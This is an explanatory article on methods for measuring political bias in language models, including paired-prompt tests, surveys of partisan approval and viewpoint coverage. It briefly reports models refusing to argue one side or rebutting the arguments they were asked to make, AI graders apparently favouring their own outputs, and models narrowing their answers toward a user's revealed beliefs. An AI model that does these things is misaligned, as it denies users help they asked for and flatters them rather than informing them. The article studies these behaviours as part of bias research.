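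Another approach is to give a model a task with a known answer and check whether it does equally well for every party. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to predict how members of the European Parliament had voted. The predictions were more accurate for left-leaning and centrist groups, but they were also more accurate for the far right than for the far left.

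Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, did something similar with translation. Five open models translated 23,386 sentences from 2011 European Parliament speeches, covering all 420 source-target combinations of 21 languages. Lerner and Yvon scored the results against existing translations using two automatic measures, BLEU and COMET. For each combination, they ranked the eight political groups by translation quality, giving the worst translated group 0 points and the best 7, so equal treatment would give each group an average of about 3.5.

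The large groups near the centre scored highest. With the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, the centre-right EPP averaged 5.81 on COMET, the centre-left S&D 5.47 and the liberal ALDE 5.16. Members in no group averaged 2.40, and the left-wing NGL group only 0.34. The Greens' result depended on the measure, with 1.06 on COMET but 3.81 on BLEU.

Ranking the groups makes small differences look large, since their average BLEU scores for translations into English ranged only from 39.8 to 41.6 out of 100. Subject matter also affected translation quality, but Lerner and Yvon found that party had a separate effect. They want human judges to confirm the results before anyone acts on them.

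A left–right score would miss this kind of bias, because some groups on each side did well and others did badly. One possible cause is that large parties' language is more common in the training data. If so, a frozen model might keep translating a marginal party badly even after the party had entered government.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested four chatbots before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. Euronews (2025) lists them as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. As the authority explains in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), it used statements from two online voting aids to build voter profiles that each matched a party's views. It asked the chatbots for the three parties that best suited each profile, then compared their advice with the party it was based on. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for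 advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) puts the number of profiles at 1,500, while Euronews gives 200 for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000 for fifteen parties.

The authority's press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that the chatbots put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. Four other parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly. The authority compared the pattern to a vacuum cleaner because most progressive profiles ended up with GroenLinks-PvdA and most conservative ones with the PVV.

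The authority judged the advice by whether it fitted the voter. If all fifteen parties had the same number of profiles, a perfect adviser would put each first about 6.7% of the time. One could instead use seat shares as the reference point, on the grounds that the two parties came up so often because they were large. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each of the two parties was over-recommended under each standard.

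| Reference point | PVV | GroenLinks-PvdA |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 15 parties | +23 | +18 |
| Seats won in 2023 (37 and 25 of 150) | +5 | +8 |
| Seats won in 2025 (26 and 20 of 150) | +13 | +12 |

The bias towards the PVV, measured against parties' shares of seats, more than doubled on election day, although the chatbots' advice had not changed. The centrist party D66, which the chatbots seldom put first, went from 9 seats to 26. Seat shares are also a poor standard for advice, because a chatbot that followed them would steer voters towards whichever parties won last time.

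Measuring fit with the voter's own views avoids this problem. Elections can still affect the results, because parties write new manifestos and a frozen model may have been trained only on the old ones. The test also depends on which statements the voting aids include, but anyone can inspect those statements, unlike a chatbot's reasoning.

### Should a model agree with the voters?

The argument for using voters as the reference point is democratic. Someone has to decide where the political middle is, and an AI company's staff have no mandate to do so. A representative survey gives every adult equal weight, including those whose party lost, and is less sensitive to elections than a count of seats. Citizens would also have good reason to want to know if a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users held opinions that most of them reject.

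That is a strong argument for measuring the distance between models and the public, but a weaker one for telling developers to eliminate it. When the public splits 60 to 40 on a contested question, a model that always sides with the 60% is taking a side. A model that sided with the minority in 40% of its replies would score higher on OpinionQA, but each user would still get a one-sided answer, chosen by chance. A model that followed the polls would also have opposed same-sex marriage in 1996 and supported it in 2023, regardless of the merits of the arguments.

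The average voter's position may also be one that nobody holds, and it's unclear whose average to use for a model with users in many countries. A text about Taiwan that matched public opinion in the United States would probably look slanted in China.

Surveys may be more useful for deciding which views a reply should include than which view it should take. If 40% of the public holds one position on a contested question, a reply that leaves it out is hard to defend. It is harder to decide whether to include the views of smaller groups, because any cut-off is arbitrary and some unpopular positions have good arguments for them. For example, a cut-off of 5% of seats would have excluded the SGP and DENK from a chatbot's account of Dutch politics after the 2025 election, when each won three of the 150 seats.

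## Giving a model matched requests from opposing sides

Testers can avoid deciding where the political middle is by making the same request for each side and comparing the replies. For example, one prompt might ask the model to defend the Democrats' health care policies and another might ask it to defend the Republicans'. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models in roughly this way, and outside researchers have begun to adopt the method.

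### Anthropic's 1,350 pairs

Anthropic has reported results from paired prompts since February 2025, at first using a labour-intensive manual version. The automated version it published that November has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The model's tasks include arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay or a funny story, providing research that supports a claim, and giving its own opinion.

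An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the replies on three criteria:

- Even-handedness: whether the model helps both sides equally well.
- Opposing perspectives: whether a reply acknowledges the other side through caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals: whether the model declines the request.

Newer models have since replaced all six that Anthropic tested.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its company's system prompt |
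|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four models as similar because each run generates new replies, so the scores vary. GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to the missing system prompt, although Gemini also had none and scored highest.

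The even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favors, so we can't tell from Llama's 66% which side got the worse essays. It also counts two refusals as equal treatment, so a model that declined every request would score 100%. Anthropic therefore reports refusal rates separately, which ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

The score for opposing perspectives is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of replies, compared with 31% to 35% for Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4. Acknowledging the other side helps users who want to understand an issue, but it is a nuisance when they need a speech for a debate. The average can also hide a slant, since a rate of 50% could mean caveats in half of the essays for each side, or in every conservative essay and no liberal ones.

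Anthropic now includes the test in its system cards, the testing reports it publishes when it releases a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. On 1,350 pairs, that means failures fell from about 69 to about 23. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

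Anthropic's best models fail so rarely that the test no longer separates them very well. The 98.3% also can't be compared directly with the scores from November 2025, because Anthropic updates the evaluation and older models' scores shift as a result. The comparison with Mythos 5 is safer, since the card gives both models' results on the updated version.

All these figures come from single replies to short prompts about American politics. A model could treat both sides equally in its first reply but then drift towards the user's side over a long conversation, and the test would not detect the drift.

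### OpenAI's five versions of each question

OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, which it drew from party platforms and from cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting. Each set has one neutral question, plus a mildly slanted and an emotionally charged question from both the liberal and conservative sides. On immigration, the charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one refers to immigration as an invasion. The neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

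The grader, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, checked for five kinds of bias:

- User invalidation: dismissing the user's view on political grounds, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: repeating and amplifying the slant of the question.
- Personal political expression: presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one side of a question that has several legitimate ones, unless the user asked for one side.
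- Political refusals: declining to answer without a valid reason.

On the resulting scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's bias is about 30% lower. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, where they showed bias mostly by offering personal opinions, covering one side or escalating. Charged liberal questions increased bias more than charged conservative ones.

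That last result is hard to interpret because the questions differ in more than their political slant. The mildly liberal question on immigration asks why conservatives oppose immigrants from the southern border, while the mildly conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. Good answers would differ anyway, since one question is about motives and the other is about costs. The models may follow liberal users more readily, or OpenAI's staff may have written more provocative liberal questions.

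OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of replies show signs of political bias. Most replies are about other subjects, such as recipes, code and homework, so the rate among political replies would be higher. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

### A neutral text between a model's own two cases

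*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used opposing requests to build a scale. Each model wrote a case for something, a case against it and a neutral text, and the researchers measured where the neutral text fell between the two cases. The model's own cases set the ends of the scale, so the researchers didn't have to locate the middle of public debate.

They did this for all 2,464 combinations of 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. Most of the models were smaller ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages of each kind, each from a different prompt, for a total of about 74,000. One prompt asked for a news article on climate change that focused on mitigation, "supporting" environmental policies. Other prompts replaced "supporting" with "critical of" or with a neutral word such as "regarding".

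Amayuelas and colleagues converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each combination they then fitted a probe, a weighted sum of those numbers that separates the ten passages in favour from the ten against, and applied it to the neutral passages:

score = 2σ(x·β) − 1

Here x is the passage's list of numbers, β is the list of weights, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A passage that reads like the case in favour scores close to +1, one that reads like the case against scores close to −1, and 0 is the boundary. The researchers repeated this with three different ways of converting text into numbers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them.

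The scores varied a great deal. The table divides the variation by source.

| Source | Share of all variation | Share after setting aside prompt wording |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for the same model, language and topic | 88.0% | – |
| Language of the prompt | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model | 1.4% | 12% |

The language of the prompt therefore mattered about five times as much as the choice of model, but the wording of the request mattered far more than either. When Amayuelas and colleagues removed the randomness from five models' writing, the share due to wording hardly changed. Results from a test that uses one prompt per topic mostly reflect how that prompt is worded.

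No language leaned much in one direction across topics. The models' neutral texts in Portuguese and Chinese were 1.2 units apart on public transport, but on other topics the gap narrowed or reversed. The pattern was similar across models, and the average of any ten models correlated with the eleventh at a mean of 0.61.

Some of this may come from the translation. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompts' phrases into each language once, and every model received the same translations. Amayuelas and colleagues also measured the effect of using a different synonym in the same language. After correction for noise, changing the synonym moved the neutral text by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. An awkward translation could explain part of the language effect, but it could explain all of it only if it mattered much more than a change of synonym.

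In a small check, three people rated neutral passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian without seeing the probe's scores. Their ratings of individual passages correlated with the probe's scores at 0.31 to 0.37, while the two English raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.64. Averaging by topic raised the correlations with the probe to between 0.51 and 0.77. The probe therefore gives a rough idea of how a group of passages reads, but it is a poor guide to individual passages.

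Measuring a model against a scale built from its own texts can also miss a slant. Suppose readers rate texts from 0 (entirely against a policy) to 100 (entirely in favour). They give the model's case in favour 90, its weak case against 30, and its neutral text 60. The neutral text is halfway between the two cases, but readers find that it leans in favour. The probe does not simply average the two cases, but it would also miss a slant that affects all three texts equally.

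Directly comparing a model's responses to matched requests from opposing sides can reveal uneven treatment. Amayuelas and colleagues used Anthropic's grading procedure on 12,318 pairs of passages, with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, and found that 14.5% of the pairs were uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. All 11 models did worse on those three topics.

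When the help was uneven, the grader found the model favoured the "for" side 11.5 times as often as the "against" side. On some topics "for" meant supporting gender policies, migration or environmental policies, and on others it meant supporting national identity, defence operations or religious practice, so the imbalance is not necessarily a left-wing slant in the American sense. The topics also included "medical services" and "school systems", which hardly anyone opposes outright, so some weak cases against may reflect an odd request.

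### Who chooses the topics, pairs and weights

Paired prompts need no outside midpoint, so the gap between a frozen model's two replies stays the same after an election, even if the parties trade places on the issue. But the tester still has to decide what counts as the opposite of a request. The partner of "argue for a wealth tax" could be a request to argue against one or to argue for cutting income tax, and a model might do well with one and badly with the other. Pairs also cover only two sides. Someone who wants both open borders and a much smaller state fits neither side of most American pairs, and a model could serve that person badly without scoring any lower.

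Then there is the weight of each topic. Suppose a model scores 98 on nine topics and 60 on the tenth, immigration. With equal weights, its overall score is

(9 × 98 + 60) ÷ 10 = 94.2

Now suppose immigration dominates the next election, and the tester gives it 40% of the weight and divides the other 60% among the nine remaining topics:

0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 60 = 82.8

The frozen model's score has fallen 11.4 points even though its replies haven't changed. The overall rate of 85.5% that Amayuelas and colleagues found would also fall, though less sharply, if the weak topics counted for more. If the three weak topics averaged 68%, the other eleven must have averaged about 90%, and giving the weak three half of the weight would lower the overall rate to about 79%.

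Anthropic suggested that an ideal test might weight topics by public concern. There is a good argument for this, because a model's handling of immigration matters more when millions of people are asking about it. But politicians strongly influence what concerns the public, so a president could lower a model's score by talking about the border every day.

Equal weights avoid this, but they aren't neutral either, because splitting immigration into border security, asylum and deportation triples its weight. The best solution is probably to use the same weights for comparisons over time and to publish the score for each topic, so that readers can apply their own weights.

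Topic scores need more data than an overall score, though. With nine pairs per topic, as in Anthropic's test, one failed pair lowers a topic's score by 11 points. Because wording mattered so much in the work of Amayuelas and colleagues, a tester would want dozens of differently worded pairs on each topic before saying that a model treats the two sides unevenly on immigration, for example.

### How far AI graders agree

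Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against two other models. It agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on whether a pair was even-handed 94% of the time, and with GPT-5 92%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time.

These percentages sound better than they are, because most pairs pass. If two graders each pass 90% of pairs at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

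kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 92% agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa is 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The humans' 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.17 if 82% were also expected by chance. So the AI graders were more consistent than people, but they may have shared mistakes. People may also disagree because they hold different politics, which is useful for judging whether both sides would find the replies fair.

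Amayuelas and colleagues found weaker agreement when three AI graders scored the same 2,419 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of them even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini 97.2%. Their figures imply that the two agreed on about 88% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.28. The two graders' even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4. The researchers read 12 of the disputed cases themselves and sided with Gemini in 11. GPT-5.4 mini had tended to pass a pair if both replies contained substantial text, even when one had not done what the prompt asked. Anthropic had noticed a similar tendency in GPT-5, which also passed some pairs in which one side's argument was clearly deeper or better supported.

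Twelve cases are a weak basis for choosing a grader. Nobody outside the team checked the even-handedness grades either, since the three human raters looked only at the neutral passages. The 14.5% is best read as the result from one fairly strict grader. The finding that gender, immigration and climate change were the weak topics is more reliable, because it held with all three graders.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) found an even wider gap between graders. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. Four AI graders rated Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's articles on the same 1,394 members of government. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, yet all four graders, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. An AI grader's ranking therefore seems more trustworthy than its percentages, and a score of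 95% is hard to interpret without knowing which grader produced it.

### Companies that test their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the topics, wrote the criteria and used their own model as the main grader. An AI grader can favour its own writing. Amayuelas and colleagues found that Cohere's Command A rated its own pairs as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two graders did. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed almost no favouritism of this kind. In the encyclopedia study, Grok's ratings showed the smallest difference between Grokipedia and Wikipedia, about a sixth of the difference in Claude's ratings. Grok may have been lenient towards its own work, though it still rated Wikipedia as less biased.

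Anthropic's results show little sign of blatant favouritism towards its own model, since they put Gemini and Grok slightly ahead of Claude. The models' even-handedness scores were similar when GPT-5 was the grader, with a correlation of 0.86. However, a high correlation is easy to get with six models when one scores far below the rest.

A more serious worry is that a company can train for its own test. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for discussing politics in a balanced way and tells it to be even-handed in the system prompt, so a rising score may partly reflect Claude getting better at the kind of request Anthropic thought of. Outsiders can check this with new pairs, because Anthropic published the prompts and the grader's instructions. When Amayuelas and colleagues applied the procedure to their own pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81.2%, GPT-5.4 mini 83.7% and Gemini 3 Flash 99.6%.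 These results show that a score in the high nineties on one set of pairs may not carry over to another, but they don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because the models were small and were tested in 16 languages with Gemini as the grader.

OpenAI's test is harder to check. It covered only OpenAI's own models, and the post describing it gives a simplified version of the grader's instructions. OpenAI also wrote the reference answers it used to refine the grader.

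### One-sided answers to neutral questions

In a typical pair, each prompt already takes a side. A model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty, score 100%, and still give only the arguments against it when someone asks whether the death penalty is a good idea. Many people probably ask about politics this way, without taking a side in the question.

The Washington Post tested this in June 2026 by asking six chatbots political questions. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the newspaper used the companies' APIs, provided no personal information about a user, and limited each answer to 30 words. It then classified the arguments in each answer as left-leaning or right-leaning. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results.

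| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers, and Claude in the other 57%. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Grok gave only right-leaning arguments more often than any other model did, including on trans rights, but it gave only left-leaning arguments even more often. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

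These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding of little or no bias on neutral questions. GPT-5.5 is newer than the models OpenAI tested, and the questions and grading were different, but the word limit probably matters most. A model that would normally set out two sides in 300 words has to choose what to keep when it has only 30. Still, Gemini fitted both sides into nearly every answer, so the limit didn't force the others to drop one. The test is good evidence of which side a model keeps when space is short, but weaker evidence of what users see in ordinary conversations.

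Sorting arguments into left and right also makes the results depend on current politics, which paired prompts avoid. The share of answers that give both sides is more stable, because swapping the labels doesn't affect it. It would be the better figure to track from year to year, as long as the questions stay the same.

### When one side has better evidence

The Decoder objects that right-leaning positions on some of the Post's topics conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, and that asking for a conservative answer on them therefore means treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion. Gemini gave an uncomfortable example when the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. It was the only model to offer an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy.

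The same objection applies to paired prompts, though its force depends on the task. Equal effort is a fair standard for persuasive essays, because a good writer, like a good lawyer, can argue a weak case well without lying. But some of Anthropic's prompts ask for the research that supports a position or for an evaluation of the evidence. If forty good studies support one side and three support the other, honest replies to those prompts will be unequal. A grader that compares the strength of the evidence will mark the model down, and the model could improve its score by padding the weak side or leaving out some of the forty studies.

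Dropping settled questions from the test would help, but on many contested questions the evidence also favors one side on some point. A better fix might be to compare each reply with the best honest reply available to that side. Suppose the best honest case for one side would score 90 points and the best for the other would score 60. If a model's replies score 90 and 60, the raw gap is 30 points, but the model has argued both sides as well as the evidence allows. If they score 90 and 40, the second reply falls 20 points short of the best available. Someone has to estimate these best possible scores, though, and experts may disagree about them along political lines.

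Unequal evidence doesn't justify every uneven pair of replies. In the disputed cases that Amayuelas and colleagues read, models asked to argue against a position sometimes answered a different question, listed the requested arguments and then rebutted each one, or refused to take the side and gave a balanced overview instead. Across all eleven models, refusals to argue against a position outnumbered refusals to argue for one by 2.86 to 1, mostly because of three models.

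## Asking people on each side whether an answer is fair

An AI grader can compare two replies, but researchers have to ask liberals and conservatives to find out whether they would accept them as fair. Wikipedia's neutrality policy similarly requires editors to write about a dispute so that all the main participants could agree that the article presents their views accurately. In early 2025, Stray turned this policy into a standard for language models called maximum equal approval. Stray and four colleagues later defined the standard formally and tested it on thousands of Americans in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*.

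### The best answer that both sides approve equally

For a prompt x and an answer y, let s₁(x, y) be the approval of people on one side of the issue and s₂(x, y) the approval of people on the other. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Maximum equal approval then picks

y* = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

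Suppose a survey tests three answers:

| Answer | Approval on side 1 | Approval on side 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| B | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| C | 55% | 55% | 0 points |

C has the smallest gap, but B scores higher on both sides, so C is not on the frontier. A and B are both on it, because switching from either one to the other lowers the score on one side. The rule selects B because it has the smaller gap of the two. A rule based only on the gap would select C, or even an answer that everybody hated equally.

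Stray and colleagues also consider measuring imbalance by the ratio of the two sides' approval, or choosing the answer with the highest approval from its less satisfied side. If answers can vary smoothly, all of these methods select the point on the frontier where the two sides' approval is equal. They can disagree when there are only a few answers to choose from. Suppose 75% of one side and 58% of the other approve of one answer, while 57% and 59% approve of a second. The second has the smaller gap, but the first has slightly higher approval from its less satisfied side. In their study, the choice of method made little difference.

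Now suppose the survey had 100 people on side 2, and 20 moderates among them, who all approved of B, stop taking a side. B keeps 40 approvals among the remaining 80 people, so its approval on side 2 falls from 60% to 50%. The gap grows from 2 points to 12 even though neither B's wording nor anyone's opinion of it has changed.

The moderates' departure can change which answer counts as neutral. Suppose a fourth answer, D, argues side 2's case more bluntly and began with 57% approval on side 1 and 58% on side 2, both lower than B's. If only 10 of the 20 moderates liked D, then 48 of the 80 people left on side 2 approve of it, or 60%. The gap between the sides is now 3 points, and a developer who followed the rule would replace B with D.

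### Twenty issues and 208,152 ratings

Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that depend mainly on values, such as abortion, gun control and deportation. They used a standard survey question on each issue to sort people into two sides. For each issue, they also collected ten prompts that ranged from neutral questions to angry ones, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts.

Each prompt had eight answers of about 150 words. Five models each gave their default answer, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: a case for each side, and a balanced answer that condensed the two cases into paragraphs of equal length. The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated how much they agreed with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings.

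The table gives average approval over the 20 issues, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on the frontier | Issues where it won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
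| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

These are average ratings, not percentages of people. A score of 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so even the balanced answers earned only mild approval. Still, each side rated them only 0.06 lower than an answer that argued for its own position, which suggests that a balanced chatbot wouldn't lose many partisan users.

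The drop in approval was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval was 0.26 lower for the balanced answer on abortion than for the conservative one, and liberals' approval was 0.14 lower for the balanced answer on moving police funding to social services than for the liberal one. The balanced answers gave both sides equal space, so Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

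The default answers of four of the five models did better with liberals overall, and GPT-5.4 had the largest gap. But on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the default answers did better with conservatives. Grok looks almost perfectly balanced on average, but it leaned liberal on abortion and affirmative action and conservative on deportation and taxing the wealthy. It was on the frontier for only one issue in twenty, which makes it a real example of answer C.

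On every issue, at least one type of answer had an approval score above 0.60 from both sides, and the best types on hate speech and vouchers reached 0.70. Approval from both sides was harder to get on abortion and health care. Approval also fell when the prompt was politically or emotionally charged.

The standard applies to individual answers, but the study collected only 29,736 readings of 1,600 answers. That is about 19 readers per answer across both sides, too few to judge each answer separately. The results therefore compare averages over the ten prompts on each issue, and where two kinds of answer scored close together, the difference may be due to chance. GPT-5.4 wrote the balanced answers using a special two-stage procedure, so their success is evidence for that format but not for any company's default answers.

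Average agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" was at most 0.02 lower for balanced answers than for answers that argued only the reader's own side. People apparently find a one-sided answer quite fair if it is on their side, which raises doubts about what they mean by "fair". A developer therefore can't learn much about fairness by asking users whether its model is fair, unless it also checks that people on the other side agree.

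### "Which party does this favour?"

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked people about slant instead of approval. They showed 10,007 Americans pairs of unlabelled answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 judgments (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. The slant people saw in OpenAI's models was four times as strong as in Google's, which people saw as closest to neutral.

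For example, when asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable. Its answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers placed it on the left. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states disagree. Across the study, this instruction reduced perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and people rated the neutral answers higher in quality. Those answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often, so some of the improvement may come from tone.

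An answer can be rated as unslanted and still get low approval. A refusal, for example, favours neither party, but few people on either side would be satisfied with it. A Democrat can also approve of an answer because they think it favours Democrats.

A party's change of position also affects the two questions differently. Readers need to know what the parties currently stand for to say which one an answer favours. An answer in favour of free trade would have seemed Republican in 1993 and might well seem Democratic now. Approval doesn't depend on party labels, because Stray and colleagues divide people by their position on the issue itself. If the parties swapped positions on tariffs while voters kept their opinions, the answer's perceived slant would reverse but its approval on each side would stay the same. Sorting by issue also describes people better, since most of PARETO's participants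 gave a mixture of liberal and conservative positions, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the general left–right division.

In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of the slant study, which tested models released by late summer 2025. Grok seemed the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model that didn't clearly lean left. Grok's near-zero average gap in PARETO doesn't necessarily contradict this, since the studies used different versions of Grok and different prompts, and asked different questions about the answers.

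The studies conflict more directly over what partisans want. In Hall's data, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher than slanted ones, including those slanted their own way. In PARETO, each side approved most of answers arguing its own case. PARETO is probably the better guide, because the researchers decided which answers would be one-sided. In Hall's study, readers judged both slant and quality, and someone who agrees with a one-sided answer may not notice the slant.

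Hall also found that AI graders often disagree with people about slant, which he counts against the companies' paired-prompt scores.

### Counting the viewpoints in an answer

A division into two sides leaves out people who agree with neither. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, therefore measured how much of the Overton window an answer covers. The Overton window is the range of opinions that people currently treat as reasonable, and

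coverage = number of viewpoints represented ÷ number of viewpoints in the window

The viewpoints came from 1,208 Americans, who wrote short statements of their opinions, voted on one another's statements and rated answers from eight models. Each group of people who voted alike counted as one viewpoint. An answer represented a viewpoint if the group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average for how well it reflected their perspective.

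The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. Suppose an answer represents only two of them, the call for stricter laws (supported by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%). Its coverage is 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its share of participants, which gives about 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66.

The eight models, all now outdated, had average coverage between 0.35 and 0.41 over 60 questions. The best answers from all eight together covered only 0.69. On the weighted version, seven models scored below 0.52, the score a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that members of large groups may disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which makes a high average harder to reach.

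A model can have high coverage and still seem slanted. OpenAI's o4-mini had the second-strongest slant in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, but the highest coverage on the questions the two studies shared. A bland centrist answer, by contrast, may seem neutral to everyone but leave out most people's reasons. Across the seven models in both studies, the more neutral ones tended to have lower coverage (a correlation of −0.41), but seven models are too few to rule out chance.

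Adding a viewpoint never lowers an answer's coverage, although it may make the answer tediously long or annoy other readers. Maximum equal approval accounts for both drawbacks. But coverage has the advantage of showing a developer what is missing. It can also expose flattery. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which uses a similar measure, found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief.

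The Overton window moves, so the coverage of an unchanged answer changes too. If a presidential campaign makes a seventh position on guns respectable, the coverage of the answer above falls from 0.33 to 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29. If support for stricter laws drops from 61% to 50% and the mixed position stays at 5%, the weighted score falls from 0.66 to 0.55. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say tests need to keep up with such shifts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the score depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible.

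Surveys are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried to replace the human raters with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its predictions differed from people's ratings by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging a person's ratings of the other seven answers. They also report a correlation of 0.88 between the models' rankings with human and AI ratings, but they replaced one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in the predictions but second to last in the human ratings.

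### Readers who see bias against them

People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect and have replicated it many times. Any method that relies on readers' judgment has to account for it, because if both sides think a careful answer favours the other, their complaints are poor evidence of slant.

Stray replies that the standard still identifies a best answer when approval is low. He guessed that the winning answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20% of each side. PARETO's balanced answers got much higher approval on American issues, so hostility towards balance seems manageable on most of those issues.

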